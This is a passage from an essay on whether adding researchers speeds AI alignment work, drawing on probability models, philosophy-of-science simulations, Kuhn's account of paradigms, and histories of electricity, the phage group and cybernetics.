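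The benefit of adding researchers therefore depends largely on which parts of alignment are serial. Soares thinks that many people can observe the behaviour of existing AI systems at the same time, whereas theoretical work needs the right concepts first. He compares this theoretical work to Einstein's development of general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry. He also believes that a field sometimes has to train a new generation on flawed concepts before anyone can replace them. If alignment needed three such rounds, no amount of hiring could fit them into five years. Engineering-like work has fewer such dependencies, and a field could move from theory to this kind of work once someone found a framework that others could apply.

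The amount of serial work is hard to estimate in advance because nobody can list the steps to an unknown solution. For past results, a historian could ask which earlier results each step needed. Different people could have done independent steps at the same time, even if one person did them in sequence.

### Approaches that may never work

In the models so far, every approach succeeds given enough time. In alignment, many approaches may be hopeless, and a common reply to Soares is that adding people makes it more likely that someone is working on a sound one. If each approach independently has a 5% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one of n approaches is sound is 1 − 0.95^n, which is 40% for 10 approaches, 64% for 20 and 87% for 40.

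This is a strong argument for a broad search, but not for increasing returns. The first ten approaches add 40 percentage points to the chance of success, and the next ten add 24. Returns are close to constant only while the total chance is small. Suppose the time a sound approach takes to produce a solution is exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 years, and the field has 20 years. Ten approaches then have a 22% chance of producing a solution in time, twenty have 39%, and forty have 63%. The first doubling multiplies the chance by 1.8, and the second multiplies it by 1.6. If sound approaches always took 30 years, the chance would be zero in all three cases.

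Helm-Burger favours a broad search of this kind, with a hundred or a thousand small teams, each made up of a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager. He assumes that perhaps 1% of the teams would succeed. If their chances are independent, a hundred teams have a 63% chance of at least one success, and a thousand are almost certain to have one. The person who opened the discussion replied that this only means having many serial researchers work at once and hoping that one succeeds. That is a fair description, but for someone who would welcome a solution from any team, the objection matters only if every approach has a long serial part.

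The approaches also need to be different enough to fail for different reasons. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an assumption shared by the whole field is wrong, in which case none of its approaches can work. If the assumption is right, each approach has an independent 10% chance of being sound. Any single approach still has a 5% chance, but the chance that at least one is sound is now only 33% with 10 approaches, 44% with 20 and 49% with 40. Adding approaches can't raise it above 50% unless some of them drop the assumption.

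In this situation, recruiting people with different training may achieve more than recruiting a larger number of people with similar training. Trammell makes the same point about AI systems used as researchers. Copies of one model currently have highly correlated biases, and a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. A field could estimate how correlated its approaches are by recording why people abandon them. If people abandon most of them because of the same objection, the number of approaches overstates how widely the field is searching.

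### Learning from other people's failures

Even teams that share no positive results can save each other time by reporting what failed. Suppose only one of 20 candidate approaches is sound, and a team needs five years to test each. One team testing them in random order would take 52.5 years on average to find the sound one. If four teams each choose their own random order and ignore the others' failures, the first success comes after 22.6 years on average. If they divide the list and trust each other's negative results, it comes after 15 years on average.

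Going from one team to four thus corresponds to an ε of about 0.6 without sharing and 0.9 with it. Sharing dead ends removes most of the duplication, but it can't raise ε above 1, because in this model no team's result makes another test faster. A failure might rule out a whole family of approaches if it revealed why they could not work. Four teams could then finish in less than a quarter of the time that one team would need if it learned nothing general from its failures. But a single team could also learn from its own failures, so part of that gain would not come from having more teams.

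Teams can learn from each other's failures only if they agree on what counts as a failure. In a field without common standards, a critic may think a result refutes an approach while its supporters see a minor obstacle. A newcomer who doesn't trust the critic will have to repeat the test. Researchers could measure this by checking how often new projects take up ideas that earlier groups reported as failures, and whether they do so because they found a mistake in the earlier result or because they didn't know about it or accept it.

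### Finding compatible colleagues

Soares's failed attempts to make leading researchers work together may have involved too few people. Helm-Burger says that, in his experience of academia, even among competent people interested in the topic, only about one pair in 200 to one pair in 1,000 has a similar enough view of a new problem, and gets on well enough, to make each other more productive. He is therefore not surprised that about ten new alignment researchers had not produced a match. Ten people form 45 pairs, so at his odds the chance of at least one match is between 4% and 20%.

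If he is right, a field can have increasing returns that would not be noticeable in a small group. If any two researchers have a one in 1,000 chance of being compatible, about 26% of researchers in a field of 300 have at least one compatible colleague, and about 45% do in a field of 600. If these people all find each other and become twice as productive as they would be alone, doubling the field multiplies its output by 2.3, which gives an ε of 1.2. With a one in 200 chance, ε is 1.13, because most people in the smaller field already have a match, and the effect fades once nearly everyone does.

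The weak point is the assumption that compatible people find each other. If researchers had to test their compatibility by working together for a week at a time, the average researcher would need four to nineteen years to find a match. Published work, conferences and good managers can shorten the search, and Helm-Burger thinks the research groups he has seen undervalue managers. His odds of two people being compatible are a guess from personal experience, but organisers of research programmes could check them by pairing participants at random for short projects and counting how many pairs do better than their members did alone.

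### How researchers distribute themselves

The benefit of a larger field also depends on which approaches the additional people choose. Philosophers of science have studied this as the division of cognitive labour. Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) considers a community that could use either of two methods to solve a problem, where each method's chance of success depends on how many people use it. The community may do best if some people use the less promising method, but nobody would use it if everyone simply chose the better one.

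For example, suppose 60 researchers can choose between two methods, at most one of which can succeed. If n people work on the better method, its chance of success is 0.6 × (1 − e^(−n/20)). The worse method has half that chance with the same number of people. If everyone works on the better method, the chance of success is 57%. If 37 people work on it and 23 work on the other, the chance that one of the methods succeeds is 71%.

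Kitcher's best-known point is that self-interest can bring a community closer to the best division. If everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning a single prize, some researchers will choose the less promising method because it has fewer competitors. In the example, 48 people choose the more promising method and 12 choose the other, which gives the community a 68% chance of success.

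If the field grows from 60 to 120 researchers and everyone works on the better method, the chance of success rises only from 57% to 60%. If researchers are divided between the methods in the best way at each size, it rises from 71% to 86%. Returns diminish in both cases, but crowding into one method loses most of the benefit of growth. But Kitcher assumes that researchers know how each method's prospects depend on the number of people working on it. Nobody in alignment has these figures, and much of the disagreement in the field is about them.

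Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon drop that assumption in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009). They represent possible approaches as positions on a grid, where the height of each position is its scientific significance. Two hills rise from a flat plain, and each researcher can see only the ground nearby. In computer simulations, "followers" prefer positions that others have already explored with success, and "mavericks" avoid positions that others have visited. Mavericks explored the hills far more effectively than followers, and adding some mavericks to a population of followers made the followers more productive. This seemed to model how one newcomer's originality can raise everyone else's output.

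Jason Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson challenged these results in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015). They found errors in the simulations and argued that Weisberg and Muldoon had not shown that mixing strategies helps. They also showed that deliberately looking for new approaches need not be the best strategy. On more rugged landscapes, where a small change to an approach can greatly alter its value, they found reason to doubt that researchers gain from learning from one another. The value of a search strategy therefore depends heavily on the shape of the landscape, which nobody knows for alignment. Researchers could at least test for ruggedness by making small changes to a working method and seeing how often it stops working.

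### The value of temporary disagreement

A field can also abandon a good approach because of a misleading early result. Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) uses the history of stomach ulcers as an example. Some doctors suspected bacteria, but a large study in 1954 found none in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea for decades. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that bacteria do cause most ulcers.

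In Zollman's simulations, scientists repeatedly choose between two treatments, one slightly better than the other. Each scientist uses the treatment that currently seems better and shares the results with some of the others. When everyone sees all the results, a run of bad luck can lead the whole community to abandon the better treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Communities with fewer connections learn more slowly but settle on the better treatment more often. Communities whose scientists start with strong opinions are also less likely to abandon a treatment too soon. But a community with both few connections and strong opinions can go on disagreeing for far too long.

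If a test of a good approach gives a misleading negative result 30% of the time, a field that abandons approaches after one negative result will lose a good one 30% of the time. If five groups test the approach independently and the field follows the majority, it will lose the approach only 16% of the time. A small field may not have five groups to spare, so growth can make a field's judgements more reliable, provided that the newcomers don't all copy the first group.

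In their 2017 paper *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor examined how far Zollman's finding extends. They found that limited communication helps only when learning is hard, because the community is small, each study collects little data, or the treatments are nearly equal. Otherwise it mostly causes delay. Conceptual alignment research may well be hard in this sense, since individual results settle little. In empirical work with cheap, repeatable experiments, sharing results quickly is probably better. Soares observes that leading researchers go their own way, which might protect conceptual work from an early mistake but slow empirical work for no good reason.

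### A limit on how much effort a field can use at once

In the search models, anyone can start a useful new approach at any time, so Trammell's criticism of the production function applies to them too. In his model, effective research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort the field can absorb. If a field can absorb 400 people, doubling its size from 300 to 600 raises effective effort by only a third, and the next 600 people add nothing. Above 400 people, dividing the work better helps more than adding people.

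Trammell mainly studies what happens once AI systems do the research that improves AI, so that the number of "researchers" can grow very quickly. If methods for working in parallel improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard forecasts are unaffected. If they improve more slowly than research effort grows but faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates explosively, but later. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

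Trammell thinks even unlimited computing power would not remove the limit. More chips allow more experiments to run at once, but shortening each experiment requires something like faster chips. AI systems doing research may coordinate much more easily than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment records without years of training. Trammell expects easier coordination to raise the limit substantially, perhaps in one large jump, but not to remove it.

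Nobody knows where the limit lies for alignment, or for most other fields. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Ideas become harder to find as work goes on, and a longer experiment would mix that effect with the effect of adding agents. Researchers could see at what group size additional agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way, then improve the coordination tools and see how much that size changes. To run this experiment on conceptual alignment work, someone would first have to find a problem with an agreed measure of progress.

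## How fields worked before and after they agreed on methods

Many fields that now have agreed measures of progress once had none, and historians have studied how some of them changed. In the best-known account, *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn calls normal science, the research people do inside a paradigm, "a highly cumulative enterprise". If he is right about how fields reach that stage, additional researchers should contribute very different things before and after it.

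### Kuhn's account

Kuhn's first example, in the chapter *The Route to Normal Science*, is the study of light. From antiquity until the end of the seventeenth century, no theory of light won general acceptance. Some writers believed that objects gave off particles of light, some that light was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and others that the eye sent something out. Each school emphasised the observations its own theory explained best, and either accounted for the rest with special assumptions or left them for later.

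Writers could not assume that readers shared their starting point, so each rebuilt the subject from its foundations. They chose their own evidence, since there was no standard set of phenomena that every theory had to explain, and addressed much of their argument to other schools. Kuhn regards these writers as scientists and credits every school with concepts and techniques that Newton later drew on, but he thinks their combined work amounted to "something less than science".

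Collecting more facts did little to settle the disputes. Without a theory of which facts are important, all of them seem equally relevant, so people record whatever is easy to observe. The natural histories of the seventeenth century mix observations that later proved revealing with others that nobody could explain for a long time, such as the warmth of dung heaps. They also leave out details that turned out to matter. Almost none of the early histories of electricity mention that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, because the bounce seemed mechanical rather than electrical.

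More people would have made this literature longer without making it easier to use, and they would not have converged on one view. According to the opening chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, someone who knows how to do science but is new to electricity may legitimately reach any of several incompatible conclusions, depending on their earlier experience, chance events in their investigation and their temperament. Soares says much the same about newcomers who try to lead alignment research.

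In Kuhn's account, this period usually ends when one school produces an achievement that draws people away from rival schools and leaves them plenty of problems to work on. Kuhn calls such an achievement a paradigm. Researchers can then begin where the textbook stops, and they write short articles for colleagues instead of books for a general audience.

Much of the work that follows is easy to divide among researchers. Experimenters measure the quantities the theory has shown to be important, compare its predictions with nature, and extend it to new cases. Even so, ε may be well below 1. Kuhn mentions a review of about two dozen measurements of the gravitational constant made between 1741 and 1901. If physicists average independent measurements of equal quality, the random error falls with the square root of their number. Twice as many measurements then give a result only 1.41 times as precise,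 so ε is 0.5 even though every measurement helps. Some steps also take a long time. Atwood's machine, which gave the first unequivocal demonstration of Newton's second law, came almost a century after Newton published it.

Agreeing on methods frees researchers from rebuilding the foundations. If that took 60% of everyone's time and now takes 10%, each researcher has 2.25 times as much time for new work. The factor is the same for ten researchers as for a thousand, so in the production function the saving raises δ but doesn't change ε. Agreement raises ε only if it makes one person's results more useful to others, which raises φ, or helps people divide the work, which raises λ. It could also lower λ, because people who share a list of problems are more likely to work on the same one at the same time. Any speed-up seen in a field after an agreement combines all these effects.

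### Electricity from Gray to Franklin

Kuhn's fullest example is electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century, when there were almost as many views of its nature as important experimenters. He names seven of these experimenters, including Stephen Gray, Charles Du Fay, Jean-Antoine Nollet and Benjamin Franklin. Most of the experimenters read one another's work, but their theories were only loosely similar.

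Gray discovered in 1729 that electricity can travel along a thread, and a few years later Du Fay proposed that there were two kinds of it. Researchers split into schools that disagreed about which effects were basic, so experiments that were central for one school were side issues for another. Those who started from attraction and from charging by friction tended to explain repulsion as a mechanical rebound, and they put off the study of conduction. Others gave attraction and repulsion equal weight but could explain only the simplest cases of conduction. Those who started from conduction thought of electricity as a fluid and had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion.

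Some people who thought electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it. In 1745 and 1746, two investigators independently invented the Leyden jar, a glass vessel that stores electric charge. Franklin, a Philadelphia printer who took up electricity at about forty, explained that the inside of the jar gains exactly as much fluid as the outside loses. He published his theory in 1751. Kuhn considers Franklin's explanation of the jar the most effective argument for the theory, even though the theory never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

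Neither Gray, who had been a cloth dyer, nor Franklin needed years of training to reach the frontier. According to Kuhn's student John Heilbron, the discovery at Leiden even depended on a visitor's ignorance. Andreas Cunaeus, a lawyer who had watched the experiments there, tried one at home and held the jar in his hand. An experienced electrician would have followed the accepted rule and put it on an insulating stand, where it would have stored very little charge. Kuhn suggests that someone exploring at random might never have found the jar, whereas Heilbron gives more credit to chance and to people who have not yet learned what everyone else is doing.

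By about 1780, researchers studying electricity could take the foundations of their subject for granted. They built far more sensitive detectors and developed reliable ways to measure charge. In 1785, Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published his measurements of the force between charged bodies. Others had tried to measure it with ordinary balances and found no simple pattern. Coulomb already believed that each particle of electric fluid acts on every other at a distance, so he built special apparatus to look for a force between small charged points. More people with ordinary balances would probably not have found his law any sooner.

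The agreement did not have to be complete. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that there were two electric fluids instead of one, and electricians disagreed about this for many years. They soon concluded that no experiment could tell the two versions apart, and both sides kept using the rest of Franklin's theory. Researchers may therefore need to agree only on what an experiment would show in order to use each other's results.

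Some people lost by the change. Franklin recalled that Nollet, the most influential electrician on the Continent at mid-century, "lived to see himself the last of his Sect", apart from one pupil. If a new paradigm leads a field to ignore the losing schools, part of the work of everyone who joined them is lost, and nobody knows in advance which schools will lose. Still, Kuhn writes that people studying electricity in the 1730s knew far more about electrical phenomena than their sixteenth-century predecessors, and Franklin relied on Gray's discovery of conduction. People could build on one another's observations before they agreed on a theory, so added researchers still achieved something.

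Nobody could calculate ε from this history, even with a complete list of electricians. In the half-century after 1740, they found few new kinds of electrical phenomena, although Kuhn believes that their research became much more effective. Counting new phenomena would make research look less productive once electricians agreed, while counting publications would make it look more productive, partly because several short articles now took the place of one book.

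### The phage group

Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria. Félix d'Herelle began isolating them in 1917, and two decades later researchers still disagreed about much of what they had seen. In the late 1930s the physicist Max Delbrück, working with Emory Ellis at Caltech, helped develop ways to track how phages multiply after infection and to count how many emerge from a single bacterium. *Vanderbilt University and the Phage Group* (1993), part of a National Academy of Sciences biographical memoir of Delbrück, quotes the electron microscopist Thomas Anderson, who later compared Delbrück's first papers to a "little green island of logic in the mud-flat of conflicting reports".

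Delbrück moved to Vanderbilt University in Nashville in 1940. The Rockefeller Foundation paid half his salary on condition that half his time was free for biological research. At the end of that year he met Salvador Luria, a refugee from Italy. Luria later recalled that probably nobody else was then studying phage as a problem in molecular biology. Alfred Hershey, a microbiologist in St. Louis, joined them in 1943.

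Their best-known early result shows how much two people with different skills can add to each other's work. A few bacteria in any large culture survive an attack by phages, and their descendants are resistant too. The resistance might come from contact with the phages or from earlier mutations. Experimenters could detect resistance only by adding phages, so they could not check for it beforehand.

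Luria proposed growing many separate cultures from a few bacteria each, exposing them to phages, and comparing the numbers of survivors. If contact with the phages causes resistance, every bacterium has the same small chance of surviving, and the numbers vary only by sampling error. With an average of 16 survivors, most cultures would have between 8 and 24. If resistance comes from mutation, the numbers depend on when the mutation happened. A mutant that appears ten divisions before the phages arrive leaves 1,024 resistant descendants, while one that appears at the last division leaves only itself. Many cultures would have no survivors, and a few would have a great many.

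Luria wrote to Delbrück about this, and two weeks later Delbrück sent back a complete mathematical theory. Their experiments, published in 1943, clearly supported mutation. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir treats the paper as the start of bacterial genetics.

At that time most laboratories used phages and bacteria that they had isolated themselves. According to the memoir *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, this made it almost impossible to build up comparable results. In 1944 Delbrück negotiated what became known as the phage treaty, in which researchers agreed to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, that all infect the same strain of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. *Temporal Stability and Genetic Diversity of 48-Year-Old T-Series Phages*, a modern study of these phages, also credits them with letting laboratories compare results.

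Such an agreement could affect ε by increasing the number of laboratories that can combine their results. Suppose two laboratories can do this only if they study the same phage. If each laboratory uses its own phage, no pair can combine results, whether there are twenty laboratories or forty. If they divide as evenly as possible among seven phages, twenty laboratories form 19 pairs that can, and forty form 95. Doubling the field then makes five times as many combinations possible, although someone still has to do the work of combining the results. The shared bacterium probably made even results on different phages easier to compare.

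In 1945 Delbrück organised a summer course on phage at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. It was open to biologists, chemists and physicists, and applicants in the first year had to pass a test on multiplying and dividing large numbers, elementary calculus and the properties of exponential functions. The course ran every year for 26 years and trained well over 400 people. Of the roughly 130 who attended in the first ten years, at least 30 became recognised phage researchers or bacterial geneticists.

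That is only about three lasting recruits a year, but the group was tiny. Its first meeting, at Nashville in 1947, drew eight people. It met at Cold Spring Harbor every year from 1950 until 1981, and hundreds of people took part. Some of the 30 might have gone into phage research without the course, but the course clearly taught many newcomers the same methods at once, so they did not each need a long apprenticeship with one of the founders. Delbrück was the principal instructor for only the first three years, and then others took over. The drain on experienced people that worries critics of rapid growth was therefore fairly small here.

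Delbrück moved to Caltech in 1947, and recruits followed. *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück* reports that about as many of those who came to phage research before 1953 had trained in the physical sciences as in the biological sciences. Delbruck (1950) edited a volume on viruses with 23 contributors. At least five of them, Seymour Benzer, Renato Dulbecco, Gunther Stent, James Watson and Jean Weigle, had joined the group in the previous three years or so.

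These newcomers did important work quickly. In 1950 Dulbecco adapted the group's method for counting phages to viruses that infect animals. In the mid-1950s Benzer, a physicist by training, used the phage T4 to map the inside of a gene and found that mutation sites lie in a line. *Genomes of the T4-related bacteriophages as windows on microbial genome evolution* describes a later example, a large collection of T4 mutants that Richard Epstein and Robert Edgar produced and shared freely. Other laboratories could use these mutants instead of making their own, which is the kind of spillover that a positive φ requires.

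Phage experiments are also unusually quick. One particle infects a bacterium, and half an hour later some 200 emerge. Researchers could test many ideas in a week, and recombining ideas stays productive for longer when testing is fast. Speed cannot be the whole explanation, though, because phages multiplied just as quickly in the 1920s and 1930s, when the literature was confused. Delbrück's counting methods, the common strains and the course all arrived within a few years of one another, so their effects are hard to separate.

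The phage group's share of the credit for molecular biology's success is also uncertain. Wyatt (1972), in *When does Information become Knowledge?*, describes a 1944 paper from outside the group as the field's generally accepted starting point. In it, Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty, who worked with pneumonia bacteria, reported evidence that genes consist of DNA. Hershey and Martha Chase supported the same conclusion with phage in 1952. A year later, Watson, who had been Luria's doctoral student, worked out the structure of DNA with Francis Crick, using X-ray images from a laboratory that had no connection to phage research.

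### Able people without a lasting discipline

Histories of science mostly cover fields that succeeded, and those fields would look orderly even if most similar groups had failed. Cybernetics is a useful contrast because it drew remarkable people in the same years as the phage group. Between 1946 and 1953, the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation held ten conferences on feedback and communication in machines, living things and societies. About twenty people attended regularly, including the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. Wiener's 1948 book gave the subject its name and made it famous.

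Cybernetics still has societies and journals, but in the United States it never became a standard discipline with departments in most universities. Its members shared a vocabulary and some powerful general ideas. They had no equivalent of the seven phages, since an anthropologist could not use an engineer's result about anti-aircraft guns to decide what to do next. Control engineers, computer scientists, psychologists and family therapists each took what they could use and developed it by their own standards.

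Cybernetics had disappointing returns to researchers as a field, but its returns may have been high if its effects on other fields are included. Artificial neural networks, for example, go back partly to a 1943 paper by McCulloch and Walter Pitts. A preparadigmatic field can contribute a good deal through ideas that people in other fields develop, and an estimate of ε based only on the field's own results leaves out that contribution.

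Delbrück's later work is a closer comparison. In the early 1950s he became interested in how organisms sense their surroundings and chose to study *Phycomyces*, a fungus whose stalks grow towards light. He led a group devoted to it and, starting in 1965, organised eight workshops at Cold Spring Harbor over twelve years. Each lasted about two months, and together they attracted more than 100 people. The group had the same leader and meeting place as the phage group, and also concentrated on a single organism. Specialists still study *Phycomyces*, but it never became as important to the biology of the senses as phage was to genetics.

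So a standard organism, good teaching and an inspiring leader are not enough. Perhaps the fungus was harder to work with, perhaps the senses were less ready to be understood through a simple system than the gene was, or perhaps other groups had already taken the best problems. One comparison isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but it is a reason not to credit everything to the treaty and the course.

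### What turns a crowd into a field

Sociologists have tried to say more generally when scattered researchers become a field. Mullins (1972), in *The development of a scientific specialty*, based his answer on the phage group. Harvey (2012), in *Social Research Glossary*, summarises the stages of Mullins's model. At first, two or more established scientists see a problem in the same new way, but they may not know each other. Then they begin to talk and publish together in pairs and threes, and to take on students. A cluster forms when they recognise themselves as a group, usually with at least three researchers with doctorates and some graduate students, at one or a few institutions. The cluster becomes a specialty when institutions regularly train and hire people for it. By then its members have spread out, and much of the community spirit has gone.

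If Mullins is right, the benefit of another researcher depends on the field's stage. While people work in pairs and threes, a newcomer helps one or two collaborators however large the field is, so doubling the field roughly doubles its output. Once a cluster forms, a useful method can reach everyone in it, so a larger cluster gets more from each method. The best time to add people would then be after a cluster forms and before it uses up its first good problems.

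But that moment would be difficult to recognise in advance. Mullins thought that most groups never affect the course of science, and that the ones that do have a theoretical programme, a place to train students, an organiser, and money. Harvey points out that Mullins supported this general model with only a few unsystematic examples. A theoretical programme is also much easier to identify after it has succeeded. For example, a visitor to the Macy conferences in 1946 might well have thought that cybernetics had one.

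Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, compare new fields, both failed and successful, with social movements. They argue that a movement is more likely to arise when high-status people are unhappy with the dominant ideas. It is more likely to succeed if it has money, jobs and equipment, places where members can spend time with possible recruits, and members who present their ideas in a way that appeals to others in the field. The phage group fits this theory well. Delbrück already had a reputation in physics, the Rockefeller Foundation supported him, Cold Spring Harbor brought recruits together every summer, and the search for the nature of the gene appealed to physicists.

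*Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), an essay on this theory, objects that it mostly lists favourable conditions and rarely explains how they make a movement succeed in particular cases. The theory is also hard to apply to research productivity. Asked about its uses in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser 2014), Frickel answered that winning ideas are those whose champions organise support for them, and he rejected the belief that the best new ideas drive science. One of his examples is the campaign against climate science in the United States, which organised early and succeeded in blocking policy. Organisation can evidently make a group larger and more influential whether or not it is learning anything, so a growing membership, new journals and new posts are weak evidence that a field has begun to make cumulative progress.

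Richard Whitley's *The Intellectual and Social Organization of the Sciences* (1984) is more directly relevant to the question of returns. It describes fields by two properties. Task uncertainty is how unpredictable research results are and how much researchers disagree about which problems matter. Mutual dependence is how much researchers need one another's results and approval to make a recognised contribution. Physics after 1945 had fairly low uncertainty and high dependence. Management studies had high uncertainty and low dependence, so researchers there could build a career without using much of their colleagues' work.

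The two properties can change separately. An expensive shared instrument makes physicists depend on one another even when nobody knows what they will find with it, and the phage treaty had a similar effect without one. Dependence on specific results is close to what φ measures, and researchers could estimate it by checking how often a new project would have been impossible without a particular earlier one. Dependence on approval is likely to narrow the range of problems a field studies, because newcomers who have to convince the same few people that their problem matters will tend to choose similar ones.

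### Growing numbers and rising returns

Diana Crane's *Invisible Colleges* (1972) explains the growth of research specialties as a kind of contagion, in which people in a new area recruit others, who recruit more. The number of researchers then follows a logistic curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. Chubin's *Beyond Invisible Colleges* (1985) reports the sociologist Warren Hagstrom's objection that straight lines or exponential curves fitted most of Crane's graphs just as well. Other critics argued that the shape of the curve depends on which publications the analyst counts.

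Even a perfect S-curve in a field's output would not show increasing returns, because recruitment alone can produce the steep part. Suppose a field grows from 10 to 20 to 40 researchers in successive periods, and each of them writes two papers per period. The number of papers rises from 20 to 40 to 80, but ε is exactly 1. People who remember the early years of a successful field may mistake this acceleration for rising productivity.

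The phage group's growth shows how hard it is to estimate ε from this kind of history. Suppose the group had grown from eight active researchers to 200 in ten years, and the larger group made 50 times as many discoveries a year. If only the number of researchers had changed, ε would be about 1.2. But if better methods had made every researcher twice as productive regardless of the group's size, the added researchers would account for only a 25-fold increase, and ε would be 1. If the methods had made everyone three times as productive, ε would be less than 0.9. We can't tell from the historical record which of these is closest, because the group changed its methods and its size at the same time.

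Derek Price, whose work on informal networks of scientists Crane built on, thought that a scientist could keep up with at most about 100 colleagues. When a field outgrew that number, it could split into smaller societies. If people learn mainly from the colleagues they keep up with, doubling a field of 300 will turn three groups of 100 into six, each no more productive than before. Returns would then be roughly constant above 100 people unless textbooks, shared software or good reviews carried results between groups.

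Frickel also warns that a case study describes a single instance in detail and is not meant to support generalisations. He would like systematic comparisons of movements across disciplines, countries and decades. To estimate ε, such comparisons would also have to include fields with similar methods but different sizes.

### No paradigm or several

In *The Nature of a Paradigm* (1970), Margaret Masterman argued that Kuhn had treated two different situations as one. In some fields nobody has a paradigm, every fact seems as important as every other, and there is little to build on. Other fields have several paradigms, each belonging to a subfield that may be technically advanced and make good progress on its own problems. Research inside such a subfield can look like normal science, even though people across the field disagree about fundamentals.

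Kuhn largely accepted the criticism. In a postscript he later added to his book, he wrote that early schools also have paradigms of a kind, and that the nature of the paradigm changes as a field matures. He had already admitted in the original text that the transitions were seldom as sudden or as clear as his description suggests, and that naming a long episode after one person, such as Newton or Franklin, is an unfortunate simplification.

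In a field without any paradigm, new researchers mostly add unconnected facts and theories. In a field with several, a newcomer who joins an established school can use everything its members have done, so returns inside that school may be increasing. Returns for the whole field depend on whether newcomers join existing schools or start their own, as in the earlier example of ten schools. However, if a field doubles by enlarging its existing schools, any school that is wrong will also have twice as many people.

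Kuhn also makes an exception for fields that form when mature specialties divide and recombine, such as biochemistry. Researchers in these fields bring working methods with them, so they need not go through centuries of rival schools. The phage group resembles these fields more than it resembles the early study of electricity. It could agree on standards within a few years partly because its physicists already knew how to analyse random events and its biologists knew how to grow bacteria. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)* describes a shift late in Kuhn's career from a historical to an evolutionary philosophy of science. In the later view, new specialties often branch off from old ones much as species do, which fits molecular biology better than an account in which a single great achievement ends a period of confusion. How much of alignment has inherited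 the methods of machine learning in this way is a separate question.

### Small steps and bold attempts

New researchers in a field without a paradigm can either work on modest problems with measurable results or try to find new foundations. *What do paradigm shifts look like?*, an online discussion about alignment research, lists several ways the two could be related. Modest work might make no difference to when a new paradigm arrives. It might help only indirectly, by attracting money or keeping cautious funders satisfied. It might lay essential groundwork, or lead people to discover something deeper by accident.

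If fields reach a paradigm mainly by accident, each added project is another chance at one, so more people help, but with diminishing returns. The same happens when a field tries more approaches in the hope that one is sound. If fields reach a paradigm mainly through groundwork, the benefit of more people depends on how much of it they can do at the same time. If modest work makes no difference, a field could double in size and be no closer to a paradigm.

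In Heilbron's account, the Leyden jar was discovered by accident, which supports the idea that fields advance through accidents. But someone still had to explain the discovery, and Franklin set out deliberately to do so. Phage research is harder to classify, because Delbrück's aim of understanding the gene was as ambitious as any in biology, while his daily work was mostly counting. The counting produced results that others could check within days, and it also moved the group towards its larger aim. Fields may be able to avoid some of the choice between pursuing a large question and doing work that can be checked quickly if they find a small system in which the large question already arises.

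One participant in the discussion, a machine learning doctoral student and self-described amateur in economic history, looked at a wider range of cases and found examples of both patterns. Engineers improved steam engines for about a century before Sadi Carnot used them to develop the ideas behind thermodynamics, which then made better engines possible. In medicine, by contrast, doctors had a smallpox vaccine and several remedies for scurvy without knowing why they worked, and they later forgot many of the remedies. Further progress had to wait for germ theory, which came mainly from the study of microbes and owed little to those earlier successes. The researchers who developed the transistor alternated between theory and tinkering, using each failed device to improve the theory and each theory to build a new device.

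About 50 years passed between Thomas Newcomen's steam engine and James Watt's, and about 75 between the smallpox vaccine and germ theory. More people might have shortened these gaps, but other obstacles also slowed progress. High-pressure steam engines needed better metals and more precise machining than Watt's contemporaries had, and Watt's patent kept other engineers from building them.

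## What publication records show about young and large fields

Publication databases record who published what each year, for far more fields than historians could study individually. Analysts can use these records to estimate ε directly. The values given earlier for prions and quantum computing are two of six that Bettencourt and colleagues estimated by comparing each year's new papers with that year's new authors.

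| Field | Subject | ε | Papers when new authors double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | A brief, extremely fast expansion of the early universe | 1.28 | 2.43 times as many |
| Cosmic strings | Thin defects that the early universe may have left behind | 1.13 | 2.19 times as many |
| Prions | Misshapen proteins that cause disease | 0.78 | 1.72 times as many |
| H5N1 influenza | Bird flu | 0.87 | 1.83 times as many |
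| Carbon nanotubes | Tiny, very strong tubes of carbon | 1.32 | 2.50 times as many |
| Quantum computing | Computers that exploit quantum effects | 1.37 | 2.58 times as many |

The formula fitted all six fields well, although some had grown steadily and others suddenly. ε was above 1 in the two theoretical physics fields and the two technological fields, and below 1 in the two biomedical fields. If paper counts measured progress, the four fields with ε above 1 would have had increasing returns.

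Bettencourt and colleagues interpret an ε above 1 as a sign of new opportunities and an ε below 1 as typical of a dying subject. Two of the fields they studied don't fit this interpretation. Research on H5N1 influenza began in earnest only after the first human cases in 1997, and the number of authors was still rising fast, yet ε was 0.87. Cosmic strings once competed with inflation to explain how matter came to be distributed in the universe. Measurements of the cosmic microwave background and distant supernovae increasingly favoured inflation, but physicists still published heavily on cosmic strings, and ε was 1.13. A field can evidently have increasing returns in papers while evidence is turning against its main hypothesis.

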